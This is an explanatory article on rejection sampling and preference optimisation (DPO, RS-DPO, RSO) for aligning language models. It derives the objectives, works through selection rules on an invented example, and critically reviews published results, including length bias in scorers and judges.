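# Rejection sampling with preference optimisation in language model alignment, and the biases that selection rules introduce

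## What are rejection sampling and preference optimisation?

Rejection sampling and preference optimisation are two ways of adjusting a language model after its main training on text, so that its answers come closer to what people want. In rejection sampling, developers draw several answers to the same prompt from the model, score them, and train the model on the ones that score best. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers in which one counts as better than the other. Hybrid methods combine the two. Developers sample answers, use the scores to pick winners and losers, and train the model on the resulting pairs. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning and is simpler. But developers have to set the scores and the selection rule before training starts, and the model learns to produce the answers these favour, even when they favour the wrong ones.

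### Learning from examples and from comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives π(y | x), the probability that the model produces y in reply to the prompt x. Pre-training fits these probabilities to a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further on example answers, raising log π(y | x) for each one. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model.

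Good example answers take a lot of work to write, and comparing two answers is easier. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it.

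From many such comparisons, developers fit a reward model: a network, often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer, that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible.

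Reward models often disagree with human choices. The reward model in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) agreed with the human choice in 73% of held-out comparisons of summaries and 70% of comparisons of assistant answers. Some of these mismatches arise because people also disagree with one another over close calls. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, reports that reward models became less accurate as the two answers became more similar.

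### The objective behind DPO

A model that simply chased the highest reward would soon drift to answers unlike any in the comparison data, where the reward model's numbers mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Developers had usually optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps generating and scoring new answers during training and typically needs four models in memory at once.

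The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the task into minimising the average of log[π/π_ref] − r/β. That average equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π_opt.

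A small β makes the optimal model rely heavily on the reward. For example, the reference model might give two answers equally often, with one scoring a point higher than the other. When the optimal model gives one of these two answers, it gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time if β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, gets rid of it. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

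r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written with nothing but two language models. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of π_opt and asking it to make the observed choices probable yields the DPO loss for a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

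loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. The standard form also ignores the size of the scores. It treats every pair as one winner and one loser, whether their scores are nearly equal or far apart, and whoever builds the pairs decides what counts as a win.

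### Two procedures with one name

In most work on language models, rejection sampling means fine-tuning on the best of N sampled answers. Lambert describes the steps in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers choose prompts and a reward model, sample several candidates for each prompt, rank them by score, and fine-tune on the top ones with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. Picking the highest-scoring of N candidates is called best-of-N. Developers can also use it without any training to choose which answer to show a user, but then they must generate N samples for every query.

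In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) turned this into a loop. In each round they sampled up to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-reward answer to each, fine-tuned on those answers and repeated the process from the improved model. On a dataset of dialogues, the average reward of a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for their best PPO run. The same reward model picked the training data and produced these scores, though a small test with human raters also favoured RAFT over PPO.

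Rejection sampling can also keep every answer whose reward is above a threshold, rather than only the best one. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) alternated a "Grow" step with several "Improve" steps. The Grow step samples a large batch of answers, and the Improve steps fine-tune the model on every answer above a threshold that rises each time. On one German-English translation benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one round of sampling and to 83.1 after two. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a simplified version to mathematics and programming problems.

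Meta applied best-of-N training to a released product. *Llama 2* reports that the first four versions of the chat model after supervised fine-tuning used only this method, and that later versions added PPO on top. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and the smaller models trained on the best of them. Some skills declined while each version trained only on the best samples from the version before, which was an early warning about selection. The third version, for example, was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines. Adding back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, although the report gives no figures for the effect.

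Statisticians mean something else by the name. Their procedure draws samples from a distribution that they cannot sample directly. They draw from an easier one and accept each draw with a probability that corrects for the difference. Applied to alignment, the SFT model supplies the draws, and the target is π_opt, the solution of the penalised objective. The acceptance probability then works out as

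exp( (r(x, y) − r_max)/β )

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. With β = 0.5, the procedure always accepts the top candidate, accepts one that scores half a point less 37% of the time, and accepts one a full point behind 14% of the time. As β shrinks towards zero only the top candidate survives, so best-of-N is the limiting case in which the scorer is trusted completely, as Liu and colleagues point out in presenting RSO, their method based on the statistical procedure. As β grows, every draw passes and the result is the SFT model again.

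### Scores and selection rules

Turning a batch of candidate answers into a training set requires two decisions. The first is how to score each answer. The scorer can be a learned reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a rule-based reward, which is computed from criteria written in advance, such as whether the final answer matches a reference, whether code passes its tests, or whether the answer stays within a word limit. The second is the selection rule, which turns the scores into training data. Examples include training on the highest-scoring answer, pairing the highest with the lowest, and keeping every pair whose scores differ by more than a threshold. Any of these rules can be used with any scorer.

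The selection rule alone can change which prompts appear in the training data, even if every score is correct. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored candidates for each. Choosing the best candidate for each prompt yields one answer per prompt. Choosing the five highest scores overall yields two answers for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best candidate scores only 0.6. If the low scores belong to the harder prompts, this second rule trains the model mostly on what it already does well.

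A faulty scorer causes a different kind of error. A rule-based reward that compares text strings will reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", and any selection rule that relies on the score will then treat a correct answer as wrong. Replacing the hand-written criterion with a learned reward model may fix that error, but someone must still choose a selection rule in advance. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build alignment data, Song (2026) likewise treats judging answers and turning those judgements into training signals as separate design choices, and argues that such choices affect the outcome along with the training algorithm.

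### Why developers combined the two

Fine-tuning only on the winning responses wastes most of the samples. With 16 candidates per prompt, the model trains on one and not on the other 15, which contain its own typical mistakes. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the first hybrid methods, attributes the poor results of best-of-N fine-tuning in its comparison partly to this waste and partly to a risk of overfitting. DPO also uses rejected responses, since every training pair needs one.

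DPO's loss requires preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the reference model writes both answers in each pair and people label them, but their early experiments reused public data. The summarisation pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity they did not know.

Pairs of answers from unrelated models may be of little use for training a model. If the model would almost never write either answer, making the rejected one less likely corrects no mistake that it actually makes. Liu and colleagues also argue on statistical grounds that the best data for estimating the optimal policy, π_opt, would be pairs sampled from π_opt itself, and that answers from unrelated models can be far from it. Answers sampled from the SFT model are closer. On-policy answers, which are sampled from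 the model in training or a recent version of it, follow the model as it changes.

The hybrid meets both needs. The model generates its own candidates, a scorer ranks them, and a selection rule turns them into preference pairs for DPO. This loses some of DPO's simplicity because it brings back the separate reward model and the sampling that DPO had removed, although the hybrid can finish all the sampling and scoring before training begins.

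### How researchers measure the results

Conversation usually has no single correct answer, so most experiments report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The judge is sometimes a person but more often a strong language model. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 instructions, and its 2024 form uses a version of GPT-4 as both baseline and judge. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and GPT-4 grades every reply from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

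A judge model can agree with people on average and still be consistently biased. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO. GPT-4 chose the DPO summary 47% of the time when asked which covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. People chose it 58% of the time. The change in instructions changed the winner because GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries more often than people did.

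*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the length of a model's answers affects its win rate. A GPT-4 model compared with its own ordinary answers has a win rate of 50% by definition. Prompting it to answer in as much detail as possible raised the win rate to 64.3%, and prompting it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. To correct for length, the paper uses a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.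 Open models trained on human feedback lost the most places in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that some of their earlier gains came from longer answers.

Instructions about length can still change the corrected figure. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single DPO-trained model scored from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The regression also does not correct for any other habit that a judge may reward, such as using lists.

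Evaluation is also harder when the judge resembles the scorer that chose the training data, because matching a preference they share then counts as progress. Meta's developers saw a version of this when they compared their chat model with ChatGPT. Their model's advantage was larger with their own reward model as judge than with GPT-4, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge.

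## How are sampled answers turned into preference pairs?

RS-DPO, the hybrid method from Khaki and colleagues at Amazon, compares all the candidate answers to a prompt and keeps every pair whose scores differ enough. Its pipeline is otherwise similar to that of most other hybrids.

### The steps of RS-DPO

Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on about 9,000 high-quality human conversations. The fine-tuned model then generated 16 answers to each prompt in a preference dataset, and a reward model scored every answer. The prompts need to resemble those in the reward model's training data, because its scores are less reliable on other prompts.

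The selection rule then goes through all pairs of candidates for the same prompt. Sixteen candidates make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. For each pair the rule computes

σ((r_i − r_j)/τ)

where r_i is the higher score, r_j is the lower one, and τ is a constant that rescales the gap. If the result is above a threshold η, the pair enters the training set with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. With τ = 1 the expression is the Bradley-Terry formula. Setting η = 0.85 therefore keeps the pairs in which, by the reward model's estimate, a person would pick the higher-scoring answer more than 85% of the time.

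Although τ and η look like two settings, they act as one. Rearranging the condition gives

r_i − r_j > τ · log[η/(1 − η)]

so every combination amounts to a minimum score gap. With τ = 1, the minimum is 2.20 for η = 0.90, 1.73 for η = 0.85 and 1.39 for η = 0.80. Halving τ halves the minimum.

The last step is ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs, with the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference. Khaki and colleagues made four passes over the data with β = 0.1. The reward model uses no memory during training, and they report that one or two mid-range GPUs are enough for a model of this size.

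The selection step is called rejection sampling because it discards the pairs below the threshold. The term usually means either keeping only the best answer or accepting answers at random, and this step does neither.

### Eight candidates and five rules

Khaki and colleagues compared their rule with four simpler ways of building training data:

- Best-against-worst pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one.
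- Best-against-random pairs the highest-scoring candidate with any of the others.
- Original annotations are the pairs already in the public dataset, with their existing labels, so the SFT model samples nothing.
- Fine-tuning on the best answer alone uses no rejected answers and no DPO.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The prompt is "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue", and the SFT model has produced eight candidates:

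| Candidate | Score | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 310 | more than two sentences |
| B | 1.6 | 240 | more than two sentences |
| C | 1.1 | 45 | correct, in two sentences |
| D | 0.9 | 180 | more than two sentences |
| E | 0.4 | 60 | more than two sentences |
| F | 0.0 | 38 | within two sentences, but vague |
| G | −0.8 | 25 | within two sentences, but wrong |
| H | −2.5 | 12 | breaks off |

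Only C does what the user asked, but the scorer ranked it third. Eight candidates make 28 pairs. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the ten pairs with a score gap above 1.73 are kept: A over F, G and H; B over G and H; C over G and H; and D, E and F over H. Best-against-worst keeps only A over H. Best-against-random pairs A with one of the other seven, so there is a one in seven chance that it keeps A over C and trains the model against its only good answer. Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring answer uses A.

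The scorer's mistake does not appear directly in the RS-DPO pairs, because the gap between A and C is only 0.9 and that pair does not qualify. The mistake still affects the ten pairs that remain. In seven of them, an answer that breaks the two-sentence limit beats one that keeps to it, and in all ten the longer answer wins. The shorter answer won in two of the original 28 pairs, C over D and C over E, but their gaps were 0.2 and 0.7, so the threshold removed both. Lowering η to 0.80 does not help, because the longer answer also wins in the four pairs this adds (A over E, B over F, D over G and G over H).

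A rule based only on gaps also ignores how good the answers are, as F over H shows. F is vague, but it qualifies because H is worse. *AIR* (2025) tested how much this matters by training with DPO on pairs that had similar gaps but different absolute scores. The model trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or more did 9.35 points better overall on the paper's benchmarks than the model trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less.

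Best-against-worst and best-against-random also leave out many comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that, when used to train a reward model, the two rules lead to the same loss and differ only in how often each comparison appears in the data. As the number of candidates grows, best-against-worst increasingly compares the very best answers with the very worst, while best-against-random compares the very best with everything else. Neither rule often compares middling answers with each other, such as C and D in the example. In tests on a varied set of instructions, best-against-worst gave more accurate reward models when pairs were scarce, and the two rules did about equally well when pairs were plentiful. Pukdee and colleagues did not test DPO, but its loss has the same form, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward,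 so the point about missing comparisons should apply to DPO too.

### What the experiments found

Khaki and colleagues drew prompts from two public datasets, taking 10,300 from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which contain multi-turn conversations, and 12,193 from WebGPT, a set of single questions that call for long answers. They used two reward models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on a mixture of preference datasets and the other on WebGPT alone. They treat the more broadly trained model as the stronger scorer.

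The table gives the MT-Bench score, followed by the AlpacaEval win rate (%) against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. All RS-DPO rows use τ = 1.

| Training data or method | Helpfulness, stronger scorer | WebGPT, weaker scorer | WebGPT, stronger scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no further training | 5.12 / 60.20 | 5.12 / 60.20 | 5.12 / 60.20 |
| Original annotations | 5.26 / 65.33 | 5.14 / 65.55 | 5.14 / 65.55 |
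| Best answer alone | 4.84 / 60.20 | 5.15 / 68.17 | 5.23 / 71.00 |
| Best-against-random | 5.07 / 70.00 | 5.04 / 69.90 | not run |
| Best-against-worst | 5.34 / 72.48 | 5.24 / 69.17 | not run |
| PPO | 5.22 / 69.23 | 4.95 / 65.17 | 5.11 / 69.83 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 5.44 / 73.75 | 5.13 / 68.90 | 5.35 / 71.91 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 5.49 / 74.17 | 5.24 / 72.33 | 5.35 / 74.92 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 5.36 / 79.67 | 5.31 / 72.91 | 5.20 / 67.56 |

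RS-DPO had the best figure in every column. Pairing the best answer with the worst beat using the original annotations on both datasets, although each method supplied one pair per prompt. Khaki and colleagues credit this to sampling both answers from the SFT model. Pairing the best answer with a random one did well on AlpacaEval but fell below the SFT model on MT-Bench, which they attribute to the random pick sometimes being a good answer, making the training signal noisy.

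Some of the advantage of RS-DPO comes from having more data. On the helpfulness prompts it produced 12,795 pairs at η = 0.90, 32,640 at 0.85 and 63,938 at 0.80, while best-against-worst produced 10,300. With the same number of passes over each set, the largest gives the model about six times as many training steps as best-against-worst. To check this, Khaki and colleagues cut the RS-DPO pairs at η = 0.90 down to 10,300. The MT-Bench score was then 5.37, against 5.34 for best-against-worst. A similar cut on WebGPT gave 5.35 with the stronger scorer, but they didn't run best-against-worst with that scorer there, so this score has no matching baseline. They give no AlpacaEval results for the reduced sets.

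On AlpacaEval, the comparison with the most similar numbers of pairs is the WebGPT run with the weaker scorer at η = 0.85, where RS-DPO used 11,458 pairs and best-against-worst used 12,193. RS-DPO led by 3.2 points, and the two tied on MT-Bench. With similar numbers of pairs, then, the threshold rule looks only slightly better than best-against-worst, if it is better at all. Its clearer benefit is that it extracts several times as many pairs from answers that have already been generated and scored.

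The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret. Khaki and colleagues compressed both the model and the reward model to 8-bit numbers to fit PPO into memory, and they stopped training after 150 to 200 steps. At 64 answers per step, PPO sampled at most 12,800 answers, while RS-DPO sampled 164,800 on the helpfulness prompts. The result shows what each method achieved on eight graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each, but it is weak evidence of how PPO would perform with more resources.

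### How robust is RS-DPO?

Khaki and colleagues describe RS-DPO as stable and robust to changes in the quality of the reward model, but their AlpacaEval results are too noisy to settle this. The evaluation used 300 of the benchmark's 805 questions, and the standard errors are about 2.6 points. If two models' results are treated as independent, they must differ by about seven points before chance is an unlikely explanation. RS-DPO's only lead that large over best-against-worst is 7.2 points, at η = 0.80 on the helpfulness prompts, and this is the best result from several settings.

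Further runs on the helpfulness prompts kept η at 0.85 and varied τ. Since both settings only change the minimum gap, all seven runs fit on a single scale:

| Minimum gap | τ | η | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.75 |
| 2.08 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 16,160 | 5.43 | 71.33 |
| 1.91 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 22,951 | 5.40 | 71.00 |
| 1.73 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.17 |
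| 1.56 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 45,668 | 5.51 | 76.92 |
| 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 63,796 | 5.31 | 77.33 |
| 1.39 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.67 |

The last two runs are nearly the same experiment, with the same minimum gap to two decimal places and almost the same number of pairs. Their results still differ by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.05 on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench difference is larger than RS-DPO's 0.03 lead over best-against-worst with equal amounts of data.

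Win rates on AlpacaEval tend to rise as the minimum gap falls, but the two loosest settings have the lowest MT-Bench scores. Khaki and colleagues say that a lower minimum helps because it adds easy pairs, which have wide gaps, as well as hard ones. However, the strictest setting already includes all the easy pairs, so lowering the minimum only adds harder ones. If the gain on AlpacaEval is real, it must come from the harder pairs or the longer training.

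The threshold that did best on one dataset did worst on the other, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use. With the stronger scorer, η = 0.80 gave win rates of 79.67% on the helpfulness prompts and 67.56% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is below PPO (69.83%) and fine-tuning on the best answer alone (71.00%), and 7.4 points below RS-DPO's own result at η = 0.85. The paper attributes the weaker results at η = 0.80 to many lower-quality pairs that kept the training from converging. Yet the helpfulness run had nearly as many pairs (63,938 against 70,510) and the highest win rate in the study.

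The number of pairs a threshold keeps also depends on the scorer. The weaker reward model's scores were closer together, so on WebGPT η = 0.85 kept 11,458 pairs instead of 33,755. Comparing runs with similar numbers of pairs is fairer and gives the robustness claim some support. With about 30,000 pairs, the weaker scorer reached 5.31 and 72.91%, and the stronger one 5.35 and 74.92%. With about 12,000 pairs, the figures were 5.24 and 72.33% for the weaker scorer and 5.35 and 71.91% for the stronger one. PPO lost more on AlpacaEval when it switched to the weaker scorer, but the 4.7-point drop is only about 1.2 standard errors. The two reward models also shared an architecture and were both trained on WebGPT data, so they may well have shared biases that swapping one for the other would not reveal.

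Length is one bias that could have helped RS-DPO, because the paper used win rates that were not corrected for it. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval from Dubois and colleagues came out in April 2024, two months after the paper's first version. For a sample prompt asking for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model's answer has about 70 words and the RS-DPO model's about 140. Hand-picked samples cannot show a general trend, and without average lengths readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from longer answers, which are a common side effect of training on selected answers.

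### Do the model's own samples make better pairs?

Later experiments mostly support using the model's own answers. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with DPO on pairs from several sources, using the same 60,000 prompts each time. The length-controlled win rate was 12.6% before training. It rose to 22.4% with pairs sampled from the model itself, and to between 15% and 16% with pairs sampled from either of two other models. Pairs with one answer from each of those two models gave 14.1%.

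The advantage did not hold for every model. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did slightly better with pairs from Google's Gemma-2-9B (24.6%) than with its own (22.8%). In both sets, the chosen and rejected answers in each pair came from the same model. The worst rule skipped scoring and always marked Gemma's answer as chosen over a weaker model's. This lowered the small model's result from 14.2% to 10.3%. Huang and Goyal found consistent differences in style between the chosen and rejected answers, such as more emojis in Gemma's, and the trained models learned these differences.

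Khaki and colleagues call RS-DPO an on-policy method because the samples come from the SFT model. This is accurate only at the start, because training changes the model while the samples stay the same. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compared fresh and fixed samples on a summarisation task. One version of DPO sampled and scored two new answers per prompt in each round. The other made five passes over the pairs from the first round, which is close to what RS-DPO does. Fresh sampling gave clearly higher win rates and rewards, while the version with fixed pairs levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

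### How much do the rejected answers add?

Fine-tuning on the best answer alone gave poor results, which suggested that rejected answers carry much of the useful information. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) disagree in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, pointing out that best-against-worst and best-against-random pairs did similarly well in the RS-DPO study. That would mean the choice of rejected answer hardly matters. The AlpacaEval results fit this reading, but best-against-random scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on MT-Bench.

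In one set of experiments, the quality of the chosen answer affected DPO results more than the quality of the rejected one. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs built from answers of five quality levels, as ranked by a reward model. When the best answer was always chosen, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever of the other four was rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved. The researchers also kept the chosen answers fixed and had the model generate new rejected answers during training. This version of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for simple fine-tuning on the same chosen answers.

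These results conflict with the RS-DPO study less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues took their chosen answers mostly from other models, so imitation alone could teach the model a good deal. In RS-DPO, the chosen answer is the model's own best of 16, which is closer to what it already writes. Fine-tuning on such answers also gave very uneven results there. With the same scorer, the helpfulness prompts produced no gain on AlpacaEval, while WebGPT produced a gain of 10.8 points.

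Developers can also fine-tune a model on selected answers and then apply DPO. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this on chemistry problems with an eight-billion-parameter model that initially scored 31.0%. DPO alone raised the score to 37.1%. Fine-tuning followed by DPO raised it to 42.8%, even though the two routes supplied similar numbers of pairs. A 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79.0% gained almost nothing from either route.

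### Other ways to pick the pairs

Some later rules still compare all the candidates but replace the fixed threshold. Huang and Goyal choose the pair with the largest score gap relative to how much the two answers differ, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other and by the difference in their log-probabilities. Their reasoning is that two very different texts also differ in many ways unrelated to quality. In the sky example, the score gap of C over H is four-fifths that of A over H, but C and H are at most 45 word edits apart, while A and H are about 300 apart, so this rule would rank C over H far higher. It would probably rank G over H, a wrong answer over a broken one, higher still. With each model's own samples, the rule raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 22.8% to 24.8% and left that of Llama-2-7B-Chat unchanged. *Finding the Sweet Spot*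 (2025) instead picks both answers at set distances from the average score, which in its tests worked better than picking the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, make the selection random. Their method accepts a pair with probability

exp((gap − largest gap)/β_rs)

where the largest gap is the widest one among the candidates for that prompt, and β_rs sets how strict the rule is. With β_rs = 1, the sky example would always keep A over H, keep C over H 41% of the time and keep A over F 8% of the time. Ge and colleagues used this rule to teach a shopping assistant when it could skip written-out reasoning before calling a tool, such as a product search. Their scorer rewarded correct calls and subtracted a penalty for long reasoning, with a larger penalty on prompts that the model usually got right.

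After training with plain DPO on the filtered pairs, the model still reasoned before every call and got only 63.8% of calls right. Ge and colleagues then added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, which can fall under DPO alone. Accuracy rose to 89.2%, and the model reasoned before only 6.1% of calls.

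## What does statistical rejection sampling add to picking the best answer?

The selection rules described so far use scores to decide which answers to compare. Before choosing pairs, RSO, the method from Liu and colleagues at Google, uses the scores to randomly discard some of the SFT model's answers so that the remaining ones resemble answers from π_opt, the exact solution of the penalised objective. The method is based on their argument that the best pairs for DPO would come from π_opt itself.

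### Where the acceptance rule comes from

The SFT model serves as the reference, so the formula for the optimal policy gives the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer:

π_opt(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

An answer with a ratio of 3 should be three times as common under π_opt as it is among the SFT model's answers. A filter can only remove answers, so it cannot make one more common by adding copies. It can thin out the others, though. The procedure therefore divides each ratio by the largest ratio that any answer reaches, M = exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), and accepts the answer with the resulting probability:

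exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

The incomputable Z(x) has cancelled. The chance that the SFT model produces y and the filter then accepts it is

π_SFT(y | x) · π_opt(y | x) / (M · π_SFT(y | x)) = π_opt(y | x)/M

M is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the accepted answers follow π_opt. On average, one draw in M gets through.

The true r_max is the highest reward of any possible text. RSO replaces it with the highest reward among the sampled answers, so the result is exact only in the limit of infinite samples. RSO also removes each accepted answer from the pool, recalculates r_max for the rest and makes another pass, until it has accepted enough answers.

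With β = 0.5, the first pass over the eight candidates in the sky example accepts A with probability 1.00, B with 0.45, C with 0.17 and D with 0.11. It rarely accepts the other four. In 38% of cases it accepts only A. B then has the highest score left in the pool, so the second pass always accepts it, and C's probability rises to 0.37.

At β = 0 the filter keeps the highest-scoring answer, as best-of-N does, or the eight highest if RSO keeps eight. At very large values of β it accepts every answer. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise. But a larger β only moves the selection back towards what the SFT model already writes. At β = 5 the first pass accepts C, the only answer that does what the user asked, 84% of the time, but it also accepts H, which is unfinished, 41% of the time.

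### From 64 samples to four pairs

Liu and colleagues used T5, an older family of Google models, with 770 million parameters for the model in training and 11 billion for the scorer. The scorer takes two answers and estimates the probability that the first is better. They scored a single answer by comparing it with a baseline answer drawn at random from the SFT model and taking the log-odds that it would win. At β = 0.5, an answer whose odds of beating the baseline are half those of the top candidate is accepted a quarter of the time.

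For each prompt, the SFT model generated 64 answers and the filter kept eight. These eight formed four pairs, which the same scorer labelled for DPO training. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time, because they happen once per prompt and can run in parallel.

RSO's filter used β = 0.5, but its DPO step used a separate constant of 0.05. By the derivation of DPO, a model that fits the preferences with this smaller constant favours high rewards ten times as strongly as the distribution the samples came from. This weakens the argument that RSO's training answers are samples from the distribution its loss trains the model towards.

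RSO also has no minimum score gap. If it kept four of the sky candidates, they would most likely be A, B, C and D. These can be split into two pairs in three ways, and in two of them C is paired with A or B and becomes the rejected answer. The threshold in RS-DPO excluded both the A-C and B-C pairs. RSO concentrates on comparisons between high-scoring answers, whose scores are often close, and reward models are less accurate on close comparisons.

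### How much of the gain comes from the filter?

Liu and colleagues tested RSO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained three models with the same loss, each on a different source of pairs: the existing human-labelled pairs, pairs sampled from the SFT model and labelled by the scorer, and RSO's filtered pairs. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, judged each answer against the reference text in the dataset. Human raters saw one answer from each of the three models and picked the best.

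| Source of the pairs | Summaries, judge's win rate (%) | Summaries, raters' choice (%) | Dialogue, judge's win rate (%) | Dialogue, raters' choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs | 67.7 | 21 | 24.0 | 15 |
| SFT model's samples | 69.0 | 10 | 39.6 | 22 |
| RSO | 71.9 | 48 | 41.0 | 31 |

RSO came first in every column. It also beat fine-tuning on the best answer alone, which won 53.8% of the judge's comparisons on summaries and 25.0% on dialogue.

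On dialogue, however, most of the gain in the judge's win rate came from switching from existing pairs to the SFT model's own samples, which added 15.6 points. Filtering those samples added another 1.4. When the model being trained had 11 billion parameters, the two steps added 14.0 and 3.5 points. Among human raters, the filter added more than the switch, raising the share who chose the model's answer by nine points compared with seven.

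On the summaries, by contrast, the judge's scores showed a smaller gain, about two-thirds of which came from the filter. Human raters gave the unfiltered samples the lowest average quality, 3.74 out of 5, against 3.84 for existing pairs and 4.02 for RSO. The existing pairs had human labels, whereas the scorer that labelled the sampled pairs agreed with people only 73% of the time. That could explain part of the drop, but the same scorer labelled RSO's pairs, and RSO was rated highest. The study was also fairly small, with 47 raters who completed a median of 16 tasks each.

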